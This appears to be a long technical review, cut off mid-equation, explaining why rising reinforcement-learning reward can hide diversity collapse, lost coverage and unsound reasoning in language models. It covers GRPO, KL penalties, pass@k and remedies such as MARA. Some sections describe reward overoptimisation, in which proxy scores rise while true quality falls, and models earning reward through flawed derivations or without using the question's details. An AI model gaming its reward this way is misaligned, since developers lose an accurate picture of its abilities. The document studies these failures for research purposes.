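# Rising training reward and collapsing diversity: why reward gains do not show that a model's reasoning is healthy

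## What a training reward measures and what it leaves out

Reinforcement learning trains a model by giving each of its outputs a score, called a reward, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Large language models first learn to predict text from an enormous corpus, and usually then learn to imitate examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning comes last, using tasks where a person or a program can score the model's attempts. This stage has brought large gains in mathematics and programming. Developers track its progress by plotting average reward against training time.

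A rising reward curve often means that a model is learning to reason. But the reward can also rise while the model's outputs narrow to a few answers, to one way of solving each problem or, in an image generator, to near-copies of one picture. Researchers call a large loss of distinct outputs diversity collapse. Some of the lost outputs are worthless, mostly wrong answers, but others are useful. The reward curve can look the same whichever kind is lost because of how the reward is calculated.

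### How the score reaches the model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt x, such as a maths problem, and the tokens written so far. The probability of a complete answer y, written π(y | x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A model viewed as a probability distribution over outputs for a given prompt is called a policy. The base model is the model before the post-training under discussion.

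For some years the reward came mainly from a reward model, a second neural network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly documented language models, replaced that network with a verifier, a program that marks an output right or wrong, and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). For grade-school word problems, the verifier compared the last number in the output with the known answer. For code, a verifier can run the output against tests. Both kinds of verifier check only the final result, not how the model reached it.

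Write r(x, y) = 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one. RLVR then adjusts the policy to make this quantity as large as possible, on average over prompts:

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term is the KL penalty. It compares the policy with a reference model π_ref, a fixed model that is usually the starting checkpoint, by means of the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) · ln [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], summed over outputs y

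The divergence is zero when the two distributions match, and it grows as the policy moves probability onto outputs that are rare under the reference model. The weight β determines how large the penalty is for a given divergence. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) notes that some recent recipes omit the penalty on the grounds that it is too conservative for long chains of reasoning.

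An algorithm still has to turn scores into changes in the model. The dominant one is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, at first with learned reward models. For each prompt the policy samples a group of outputs, 64 in their experiments and often 8 or 16 in later work. Each output i then receives an advantage, a measure of how much better it did than the group:

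A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training raises the probability of every token in outputs with a positive advantage and lowers it in outputs with a negative advantage. Suppose two outputs in a group of eight are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right output gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one output is right, it gets about +2.65. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group does not change the policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on these methods, points out that dividing by the standard deviation creates a bias by giving extra weight to questions with nearly uniform results.

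Two correct outputs in the same group always receive the same advantage, even if one uses algebra and the other a geometric argument, or if one is the policy's usual answer and the other is something it writes once in a thousand tries.

### The average reward is the average chance of being right

For a single problem, let p(x) be the total probability of all correct outputs. A correct output contributes its probability times 1 to the expected reward, a wrong one its probability times 0, and the sum is exactly p(x). Averaging over problems gives

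average reward = average over problems of p(x)

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) sets out an identity under which a rising RLVR reward means that the policy is more often right at the first attempt on the training problems. This is a real improvement, but it may not carry over to other problems. In one of the paper's runs, after the fifth pass through the data, success on the training set kept rising from about 69% to 77%, while first-attempt accuracy on separate test problems stayed near 72%.

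Because p(x) is a sum, it can have the same value however the probability is divided among the correct outputs. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove the limiting case, in which every policy that puts all its probability on correct outputs earns the maximum reward of 1, whether it spreads that probability evenly or always repeats a single output. Dymetman describes the reward as completely flat over this set of policies.

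The same thing can happen before the limit is reached. In a small example, one problem has four correct strategies. The base model uses each with probability 0.10 and gives a wrong answer with probability 0.60. Training changes the four probabilities to 0.92, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, which raises the reward from 0.40 to 0.95.

To put a number on the loss, let q_i be the share of strategy i among the correct outputs. The effective number of strategies is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

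N = exp(−Σ q_i · ln q_i)

When n strategies are equally likely, N equals n, so here it starts at 4. After training, the most likely strategy has a share of about 0.968 and each of the others has about 0.0105. The entropy is then about 0.175, and N is about 1.2. Training could have reached the same reward by raising the probability of all four strategies equally, to 0.2375 each.

| | Base model | Trained, concentrated | Trained, even |
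|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of each strategy | 0.10 each | 0.92, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.2375 each |
| Average reward | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Effective number of strategies | 4 | about 1.2 | 4 |
| Correct probability left without the favourite strategy | 0.30 | 0.03 | about 0.71 |
| KL divergence from the base model | 0 | about 1.85 | about 0.70 |

Someone who only needs to solve this one problem once has no reason to prefer the last column. But if the favourite method failed on a variant of the problem, the concentrated policy would keep 0.03 of its correct probability, while the even one would keep 0.71. Lochab and colleagues prove more generally that spreading probability evenly over the correct outputs is the unique best protection against losing a limited number of them, whichever they turn out to be.

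The last row assumes that the base model is the reference and that training doesn't change the mix of wrong answers or the wording within each strategy. The KL penalty is larger for the concentrated policy, which has moved further from the base model. But with β at 0.04, the value Shao and colleagues used, its objective is less than 0.05 below the other policy's, while both have a reward of 0.95. Without the penalty, the two objectives are equal.

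### One attempt and many

Evaluators have a second way of scoring a policy, which is to let it try repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With k = 1 this is just p, and the average RLVR reward is therefore pass@1 on the training problems. Larger values of k bring out abilities that a single attempt mostly misses. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, show a programming problem that their Codex model solved with probability 0.005. One hundred attempts turn that into a chance of about 39%. Over their whole set of 164 problems, Codex solved 28.8% with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. (They estimate pass@k from a larger batch of samples, with a formula that corrects for bias.)

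A model's coverage is the share of problems it can solve within a large number of attempts. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured coverage on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues. One open model's coverage rose from 15.9% with one sample to 56% with 250. Such gains are useful in practice when a verifier can pick out the correct attempt. They also matter for training, because a policy can learn from a success only if it occasionally produces one.

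For a set of problems, pass@k must be computed for each problem and then averaged, as *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains with its own two-problem example. Suppose a policy solves one problem with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.1, and training changes these to 0.95 and 0. The mean reward rises from 0.30 to 0.475.

| Attempts per problem | Average pass@k before training | Average pass@k after training |
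|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.475 |
| 2 | 0.470 | 0.499 |
| 3 | 0.573 | 0.500 |
| 8 | 0.783 | 0.500 |
| 64 | 0.999 | 0.500 |

The trained policy scores higher than the base model with one or two attempts and lower with three or more. With 64 attempts, the base model almost always solves both problems, while the trained policy only ever solves one. Putting the mean reward into the pass@k formula would hide this loss, because the result would be close to 1 both before and after training.

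A small increase in p, the probability of solving a problem in one attempt, raises the average reward by the same amount on any problem. Its effect on pass@k is proportional to k(1 − p)^(k−1), which for k = 64 is effectively zero at p = 0.5, about 0.08 at p = 0.1, and 64 at p = 0. Training can therefore raise the average reward while sharply lowering pass@k if the model gets better at an easier problem but stops solving a harder one.

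A probability of exactly zero is a simplification, since a language model gives nearly every string some tiny chance, but this makes little difference in practice. If the second problem's probability ended at 0.0001, 64 attempts would solve it about 0.6% of the time, and an evaluator would need almost 7,000 attempts for a 50% chance of a correct answer. Trained models do show the pattern, and their coverage sometimes ends below the base model's. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore reports pass@k at five values of k from 1 to 256, and the change in pass@256 from the base model.

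Pass@k also misses some losses of diversity. It falls when a model can no longer solve a problem, but not when the model loses a second way to solve it. In the example with four strategies, pass@64 is practically 1 both before and after training, because any correct output counts and one reliable method is enough to produce one.

There is also a cheaper statistic, which training software commonly logs as it goes. Token entropy is the average uncertainty of the model's next-token distribution. At one position it is

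h = −Σ π(v) · ln π(v), summed over possible next tokens v

Two equally likely tokens give an entropy h of 0.69, while a split of 99% to 1% gives 0.06. The logged figure averages h over positions and outputs. It is popular largely because it needs no verifier and no sorting of solutions into strategies, but it can fall without any loss of strategies. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, point out that entropy may fall because whole methods have gone, because probability has left wrong answers, or because the model has settled on a standard wording for a method it still uses alongside others.

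### A wrong score and an incomplete one

The best-known worry about training on a score is that the score may not measure quality accurately. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the usual wording of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traces the idea to a 1984 work by Goodhart.

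Gao and colleagues measured the effect in a synthetic setting, where a large "gold" reward model stood in for human judges and its scores counted as the true reward. They used the gold model to label pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept improving, but the gold score rose to a peak and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed d(a − b·d) for best-of-n and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning, with a and b fitted to each proxy.

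Part of the shortfall comes from selecting on noise. If the proxy score is the true score plus an independent error, then picking high proxy scores also favors errors that happen to be positive, so the true score rises less than the proxy score. Under simple assumptions about the noise, however, the true score would never fall. Gao and colleagues observed a fall, and concluded that either those assumptions are wrong or there is some other kind of error.

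Their experiments left open how the achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, predict that it grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation brings no gain and risks damage. More data helps only slowly, since the square root of log M grows by only about 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the range they tested. The predicted form fitted far better than growth in proportion to M or its square root, although for the smallest proxy it did no better than plain log M. They tested it by selecting and reweighting samples from a fixed model, so it remains to be shown whether a policy in training follows the same curve.

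A verifier that compares final answers with known ones removes much of this trouble but not all of it, because correct arithmetic is still only a proxy for everything a developer wants from a model. In *Tulu 3*, RLVR raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on grade-school problems from 84.3 to 87.6, while its average on safety tests fell from 87.2 to 85.5. Runs with a lower β moved further from the starting model and typically scored worse on average across all evaluations.

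Neither worked example above involves an error of this kind, because the verifier in both is perfect. Every point of reward stands for a correct answer, but strategies or problems still disappear. The score measures quality accurately and does not measure breadth. A more accurate verifier would not help, and neither would training directly on the gold model, because any score that grades outputs one by one and then averages the grades leaves out how the outputs differ from each other. Fixing that requires a different objective or a separate measurement.

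### What "reasoning health" stands for

"Reasoning health" is shorthand for five properties that evaluators can measure separately. It is not an established measure, and there is no agreed way to combine the five into one number.

In the examples, the two properties at risk are coverage and breadth of valid strategies. The four-strategy case shows that breadth can collapse while coverage stays intact. More breadth is not always better, because a problem may have only one valid method. The best possible policy then has an effective number of 1, so the informative comparison is with the base model's breadth on the same problem.

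Reasoning steps are sound if each one follows from what came before. Two mistakes can cancel and leave the right final number, which earns full reward. Yu and colleagues therefore distinguish verifier success from what they call process validity. They count a strategy only if a separate judge accepts the derivation, and they audited that judge against human labels.

If a model's reasoning causally depends on the question, it should change when a quantity in the problem changes or when the picture the question is about is removed. But a model that has learned which answers tend to be right for a type of question can get reward without using the details.

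A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A reward of 1 or 0 for the final answer does not measure calibration, because a lucky guess and a justified conclusion receive the same reward.

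## Why the training objective favours a narrow set of outputs

In the four-strategy example, a concentrated policy and an even one earned the same reward and incurred nearly the same KL penalty. Simple algebra gives an exact formula for the policy that maximises reward with a KL penalty. That policy depends only on the rewards, the reference model and β, not on the training algorithm.

### The highest-scoring policy

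Take a single prompt and write R(y) for the reward of output y. The objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) · R(y) − β · Σ π(y) · ln [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

Because R(y) equals β · ln exp(R(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · ln [π(y) / (π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β))]

The expression under π(y) does not sum to 1 over all outputs. Dividing it by its total, Z, turns it into a probability distribution:

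π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes

J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique best policy. Training with a KL penalty therefore amounts to matching the policy to the target distribution π*. This result is old, but GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use it to ask whether the target itself is diverse in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*.

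Nobody can compute Z for a language model, since it runs over every possible output. It cancels, however, when two outputs a and b are compared:

ln [π*(a) / π*(b)] = ln [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] + (R(a) − R(b)) / β

The first term on the right measures how much more likely one output is than the other under the reference model. The second is the difference in their rewards, divided by β.

### Small reward gaps become large probability gaps

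If the reference model gives a and b the same probability, only the second term remains. A reward gap of 0.1 then produces these odds:

| β | Odds of the higher-reward output under π* |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 0.04 | 12 to 1 |
| 0.01 | about 22,000 to 1 |
| 0.001 | about 2.7 × 10^43 to 1 |

GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value. At that setting, the best policy practically never produces the second output, even if the gap of 0.1 is only noise in the score. The problem mainly affects graded rewards, such as the scores of a learned reward model. The same limit applies to image generators.

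A higher probability under the reference model can exactly offset a lower reward, but only at one value of β. In one of the paper's simulations, the first of two good outputs has a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference model, while the second has a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of −5.95. The two are equally likely under π* when β is 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. A larger β favours the first output and a smaller one favours the second. The simulated policy switched from the first to the second as β fell from 0.15 to 0.10. With dozens of good outputs, each pair can be equally likely at a different β, so in general no single β will keep them all.

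### Equal rewards preserve the existing imbalance

A verifier gives every correct output the same reward, so the second term is zero for any two correct outputs, and the ratio of their probabilities under π* is the same as under the reference model. If that ratio starts at 9 to 1, it stays at 9 to 1 whether β is 1 or 0.001, so weakening the penalty does not make the rarer output more likely relative to the other.

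Both correct outputs can still become more likely. Suppose the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.36 and 0.04, and is wrong the other 60% of the time. For small β, the best policy gives them about 0.90 and 0.10. The effective number of correct outputs is about 1.38 under both the reference model and the best policy.

For RLVR, then, the formula describes narrowness already present in the reference model. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), the later version of the paper, states that equal verifiable rewards tend to produce targets concentrated on a single high-reward region. This holds when the reference model already strongly favours one region. In the four-strategy example, the reference model did not, and π* gives each strategy a probability of almost exactly 0.25.

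The formula also has a surprising implication for coverage. If the reference model solves a problem with probability p, Dymetman shows that the best policy solves it with probability

p* = p · e^(1/β) / (1 − p + p · e^(1/β))

This is never lower than p, so at the exact optimum no problem becomes harder to solve, and pass@k cannot fall below the reference model's for any k. With β at 0.04, the factor e^(1/β) is about 72 billion, and a problem that the reference model solves once in a million attempts would have a success rate above 99.99%. Real training falls far short of this and sometimes leaves coverage lower than before. Trained policies must therefore differ from π*, and this formula alone cannot fully explain the coverage they lose.

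An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for being uncertain, does change the ratio between equally rewarded outputs. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum for a KL penalty of weight β combined with an entropy bonus of weight η:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/(β+η)) · exp(R(y)/(β+η))

If η equals β, the exponent is one half, so odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1. But the bonus also flattens the distribution over wrong outputs, and unequal rewards still lead to exponentially unequal probabilities.

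### Many optima when there is no penalty

As β approaches zero, π* puts all its probability on the outputs with the highest reward. If several outputs tie, they keep the proportions they had under the reference model. With a right-or-wrong reward, the limit is what Dymetman calls the filtered model: the reference model with its wrong outputs removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to 1. It is the closest policy to the reference model in KL divergence among those that are always right.

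Setting β to exactly zero has a different result. Here are four policies for the example with reference probabilities of 0.36 and 0.04:

| Policy | Reward | Effective number of correct outputs | KL from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% a, 10% b (filtered model) | 1 | 1.38 | 0.92 |
| Always a | 1 | 1 | 1.02 |
| Half a, half b | 1 | 2 | 1.43 |
| Always b | 1 | 1 | 3.22 |

Without a penalty, all four are optimal, as is every other mixture of a and b. Any positive β makes the filtered model the best, but at β = 0.001 it beats the policy that always outputs a by only about 0.0001 of reward. The penalty also ranks "always a" above the even split, because when the reference model strongly favours one output, collapsing onto it completely incurs a smaller penalty than spreading probability evenly.

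### When the model cannot represent the best policy

The derivation assumes that the policy can be any distribution. A neural network cannot represent every distribution, and Dymetman argues that this limitation makes a small β a cause of collapse. The difference between two policies' objectives is the difference in their accuracy minus β times the difference in their KL divergence, so as β shrinks, it depends almost entirely on accuracy. If the network cannot reproduce the filtered model, its most accurate policies may be the ones that repeat a few safe outputs. To repeat one output, the network only has to learn one token at each position, whereas matching the filtered model requires learning the right probabilities at every point where correct outputs branch.

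Dymetman's toy model generates sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, as they do in 9 of the 27 possible sequences. The policy's choice of third token depends only on the second, so it cannot directly match the third to the first. At β = 0.2, the trained policy put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. The six correct sequences other than 000, 111 and 222 received almost none of the trained policy's probability, but they hold about 49% of the filtered model's.

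Dymetman stresses that the same limited model could have stayed much closer to the filtered model. But the policy that came closest by one measure was right only 39% of the time, compared with about 35% for the base model. In this toy setting, keeping the breadth means giving up nearly all of the gain in accuracy.

The policy also collapsed at small β when Dymetman removed the restriction and the model could represent the filtered model exactly. Starting from a solution found at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse, so the outcome depends on the training path as well as the optimum.

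### The dispute over the direction of KL

The KL divergence is not symmetric. The usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is called reverse KL and averages over the policy's outputs. Forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference model's outputs, so it grows large if the policy almost never produces something the reference model often does. Textbooks therefore call reverse KL mode-seeking (a mode is a region of high probability) and forward KL mass-covering.

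Two papers attribute collapse to the reverse direction. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write SQL queries. They tested it on the Bird benchmark, which matches the training data; on Spider, a different set of SQL problems; and on mathematics, which the training did not cover.

| | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics, average pass@k (k from 8 to 64) |
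|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |

On Bird, the two directions did equally well, and both beat training without a penalty. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that reverse KL speeds up the loss. The evidence for forward KL comes from the other two columns, where it preserved far more, and on mathematics reverse KL did worse than no penalty. But the forward-KL method also differed in applying the penalty only to problems that the base model solved in at least six of eight attempts, using correct answers sampled from the base model before training. Some of the benefit may therefore come from rehearsing known correct answers rather than from the direction of the penalty.

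*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the argument theoretically, treating GRPO as minimising the reverse KL divergence to a reward-weighted target. Without an entropy bonus, that target shrinks to a single best output. This undercuts the paper's conclusion, because a policy that matched a single-output target by minimising forward KL would be just as narrow. Also, when rewards are only right or wrong, many outputs tie for best, so the target need not shrink to one.

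Li, Li and colleagues' remedy, DMPO, also changes the target. For each group of sampled outputs, it computes target shares from the rewards alone, so equally rewarded outputs get equal shares however likely they were at the start. It adds a term to the GRPO objective that measures the squared difference between these shares and the policy's length-adjusted relative probabilities. They chose squared error because forward KL could make training unstable.

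On hard optimisation problems presented as images, such as finding a short route through a set of cities, DMPO's solutions scored 43.1% on average, relative to those of a conventional solver. GRPO's scored 38.4%, and the matching term alone reached only 38.5%. These scores measure solution quality, so they are at best indirect evidence about how many different solutions the policy can find.

GX-Chen and colleagues reject the focus on direction. A sufficiently flexible model that fully minimises either divergence arrives at the same target, so what matters is the shape of that target. They also work out what happens when forward KL replaces reverse KL as the penalty. The best policy is then

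π*(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y))

where Λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities sum to 1. (This form assumes that the reference model gives some probability to a highest-reward output.) Two equally rewarded outputs again keep their original ratio, so 9 to 1 stays 9 to 1. For right-or-wrong rewards this is a strong reply, since changing the direction of the penalty does not make the target any more even.

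When rewards are unequal, the direction of the KL penalty matters more than GX-Chen and colleagues' summary suggests. Suppose there are only two possible outputs, equally likely at the start, with a reward gap of 0.1 and β at 0.01. The reverse penalty leads to odds of about 22,000 to 1 in favour of the higher-reward output, while the forward penalty leads to about 20 to 1. The same β need not represent the same strength in both cases, but the forward penalty clearly reduces the probability of lower-reward outputs less. Direction can also matter when the model cannot reach its target, which is why Dymetman sides with those who blame reverse KL.

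*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a third position, that maximising average reward creates the pressure to collapse and a KL penalty only opposes it. The Bird results fit this view, since coverage in those results fell furthest without a penalty.

### Why a non-zero probability is not enough

One objection is that a KL penalty rules out collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum, points out that π* gives every output some probability if the reference model does, and concludes that the policy cannot collapse to a deterministic or "low-support" distribution.

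The proof is correct, but it sets no useful lower limit on an output's probability, and an output with a tiny probability adds almost nothing to coverage. At odds of 22,000 to 1, an evaluator would need more than 15,000 attempts to have an even chance of seeing the less likely output once. At β = 0.001, no feasible amount of sampling would find it.

### MARA: changing the target

Since the formula shows when two outputs end up equally likely, it can also be used to design rewards that make this happen. GX-Chen and colleagues call their method Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). For each batch of sampled outputs, it works as follows:

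1. Choose a reward threshold above which an output counts as good. With a verifier, this can simply mean "correct".
2. Among the good outputs, pick the one with the highest probability under the reference model. This is the anchor, z.
3. Replace the reward of every good output y with R(z) + β · [ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y)].
4. Leave all other rewards unchanged and train as usual.

The rarer a good output is under the reference model, the larger its bonus. When the new reward is substituted into the formula for π*, π_ref(y) cancels, so every good output gets the same probability as the anchor. The change in reward can be very small. If the reference model favours one of two correct outputs 9 to 1 and β = 0.01, raising the rarer one's reward from 1 to 1.022 makes the best policy produce both equally often.

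In the first test, a 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-3B, had to pick 1 or 2 at random. Either answer earned full reward if it was formatted correctly. With an ordinary KL penalty, most runs earned nearly full reward, but all except one ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. With MARA, many runs gave the two answers about equally often, with no loss of reward.

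The second test trained a chat model, Qwen3-1.7B, against a learned reward model and scored it on new prompts with a different one.

| | Reward on new prompts | Distinct ideas in ten answers | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO, a similar algorithm | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

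MARA raised both the reward and the number of distinct ideas, although with reverse KL the gain in ideas was about the size of the standard error. But semantic diversity, which measures how far apart the answers are in meaning, stayed below the base model's level in every trained version.

The third test was a search for drug-like molecules, limited to 10,000 reward evaluations. On one task, MARA found an average of 6,834 unique high-scoring molecules, against 6,569 for the standard method. But MARA scored lower on a measure that counts structurally distinct groups, with 59 against 67.

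These mixed results make sense because MARA gives the same target probability to each good output, meaning each exact string of tokens, without grouping outputs by strategy. A strategy with ten times as many correct wordings therefore gets ten times the probability. Long solutions are also a problem, because their log-probabilities can differ by 100 or more. At β = 0.01, a difference of 100 adds a bonus of 1, as much as the reward for being correct.

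### When the KL coefficient is zero

Many RLVR recipes drop the KL penalty, including Li, Zhou and colleagues' GRPO baseline and DAPO, a GRPO variant they also tested. MARA as it stands has no effect on such recipes, because its bonus is proportional to β. A right-or-wrong reward alone leaves many policies tied for best, so which one a run reaches depends on its starting point, the algorithm and when training stops.

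Training can reduce diversity even with a penalty for moving away from the base model. In the task of choosing 1 or 2, both answers earned the same reward, so the best policy would have kept the base model's ratio between them. Nearly every ordinary run instead dropped one answer entirely. That loss must come from how training changes the policy.

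## How training on a model's own samples amplifies early favourites

In reinforcement learning, the policy trains on its own samples. If one correct output is more common than another, it appears in more sampled groups, receives more positive updates and becomes more common still, even though the verifier gives both outputs the same reward.

### The feedback loop as an equation

Sinha, Elango and Liu work out the strength of this loop in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. They replace the language model with a policy that picks one outcome from a fixed list. Each outcome i has an adjustable score z_i, called a logit, and the softmax formula turns logits into probabilities:

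p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_k), summed over all outcomes k

Training moves the logits in whichever direction raises the average reward fastest. For any two outcomes i and j, this gives

d/dt ln(p_i / p_j) = p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j

Here t is training time, p_i and p_j are the current probabilities, and a_i is the advantage of outcome i, meaning its reward minus the policy's current average reward. (GRPO also divides its advantage by a standard deviation.) The derivative of the average reward with respect to z_i is p_i · a_i, so training changes z_i at that rate. The equation follows because ln(p_i / p_j) equals z_i − z_j, and so changes at the rate p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j.

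If both outcomes are correct, they have the same advantage a, and the right-hand side becomes a · (p_i − p_j). This is positive whenever i is more likely than j and the policy still makes some mistakes. A post by the AI safety research group Geodesic, *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, includes a short proof that the ratio then keeps rising.

A head start can outweigh a better reward for a while. Suppose a policy uses one method 30% of the time for a reward of 0.8 and another 5% of the time for a reward of 1, and otherwise earns nothing. The average reward is 0.29, so p · a is about 0.15 for the first method and 0.04 for the second, and the worse method's lead grows. In this model the better method always overtakes it eventually, but a real run may stop before then.

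### From 3:1 to 13:1

Take two correct answers with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10, and treat all wrong answers as a single outcome with probability 0.60. Integrating the equation numerically gives the following path, where time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates:

| Training time | Chance of being right | First answer | Second answer | Ratio | Effective number of correct answers |
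|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3:1 | 1.75 |
| about 5 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 5.7:1 | 1.52 |
| about 20 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 13:1 | 1.29 |
| about 60 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 24:1 | 1.18 |
| about 520 | 0.999 | 0.986 | 0.013 | 74:1 | 1.07 |

The second answer gains a little probability at first, while wrong answers still have plenty to lose. Later it loses probability to the first answer and ends up rarer than it began, even though the reward rises throughout.

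The size of the effect depends partly on how probability is divided among the wrong answers. If their total of 0.60 is split evenly among six answers, the ratio is already about 52:1 when accuracy reaches 96%. Training pushes each wrong answer down in proportion to its probability, so it removes six small ones more slowly than one large one, and the favourite's lead has more time to grow.

The drift from 3:1 to 13:1 also depends on the update rule. A natural-gradient update measures step size by the change in probabilities rather than the change in logits. Under that rule, the log ratio of two answers' probabilities changes at the rate r_i − r_j, the difference in their rewards. For two correct answers this difference is zero, so the ratio stays at 3:1, as it does at the KL-regularised optimum. The drift therefore comes from taking ordinary gradient steps on softmax logits. Language models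 also use a softmax, but their logits depend on billions of shared weights, so neither rule describes them exactly.

### Is collapse inevitable?

Sinha and colleagues go further than this example, claiming that probability ratios diverge exponentially and that collapse is inevitable whatever the exploration strategy, entropy regularisation or optimisation algorithm. Their equation doesn't support this for right-or-wrong rewards.

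The paper's abstract describes the log ratio as changing linearly with the difference in rewards. That is the natural-gradient rule, under which equally rewarded answers don't diverge. They do diverge under the theorem in the body of the paper, but exponential growth also requires the difference between p_i · a_i and p_j · a_j to hold steady or grow. With a right-or-wrong reward, the advantage of a correct answer is the policy's error rate, which shrinks towards zero as training succeeds. In the table, the ratio takes about 20 units of time to go from 3:1 to 13:1 and about 460 to go from 24:1 to 74:1. Over long times, it grows as the square root of time. Splitting the wrong answers into many small ones speeds this up, but the ratio can never grow faster than linearly.

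Lochab and colleagues point out that the reward no longer changes a policy once it makes no errors. A softmax policy gets ever closer to zero errors without reaching it, so in theory its favourite answer keeps gaining probability. In practice, a policy whose training stops at 99% accuracy still gives the second answer some probability.

The theorem also holds only when the objective is plain expected return, without regularisation. With a KL penalty, exact gradient training would eventually bring the ratio back to 3:1, though this could take a very long time if β is small. This narrows the claim to a slow drift towards the favourite when there is no penalty, which is still enough to remove most of the second answer's probability.

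### What small groups add

The equation assumes that every outcome contributes to training in exact proportion to its probability. GRPO instead samples a group of perhaps eight outputs. A correct strategy with probability 0.01 is absent from 92% of groups of eight and 53% of groups of 64. When it does appear, it gets a positive advantage only if the same group also contains a wrong output.

Averaged over many groups, the direct effect of training on a rare strategy is roughly what the equation predicts, because the few groups that contain the strategy boost it by a comparatively large amount. But if the strategy happens not to be sampled for several groups, it becomes rarer and is less likely to get the next boost. Training therefore amplifies chance differences between strategies in the same way as real ones.

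*Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (Li, Galhotra and Cardie, 2026) isolated this effect in a simulated policy with 300 possible responses. Two sets of 20 correct responses started out equally likely and together held about 96% of the probability. Exact updates would have kept the two sets equal. When the updates used sampled groups of 8, 16 or 32 responses, the sets' probabilities diverged, generally further with smaller groups.

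A second set of 900 runs varied the starting imbalance and included a KL penalty, with β at 0.01 or 0.05. In 832 of them, one of the two correct modes fell below an average of one sample per group of eight, a probability of 12.5%, within 1,000 steps. Only 2.6% of those modes rose back above that level in the next 200 steps. The threshold is not very low and 200 steps is a short window, but the typical mode fell quickly to almost nothing despite the penalty.

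A strategy can lose probability even in a step that contains no evidence about it. Fan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse*, explain how. They solve for the policy that a single batch of samples favours:

π̂(i) = π_ref(i) · exp(N_i · A_i / (β · G)) / Z′

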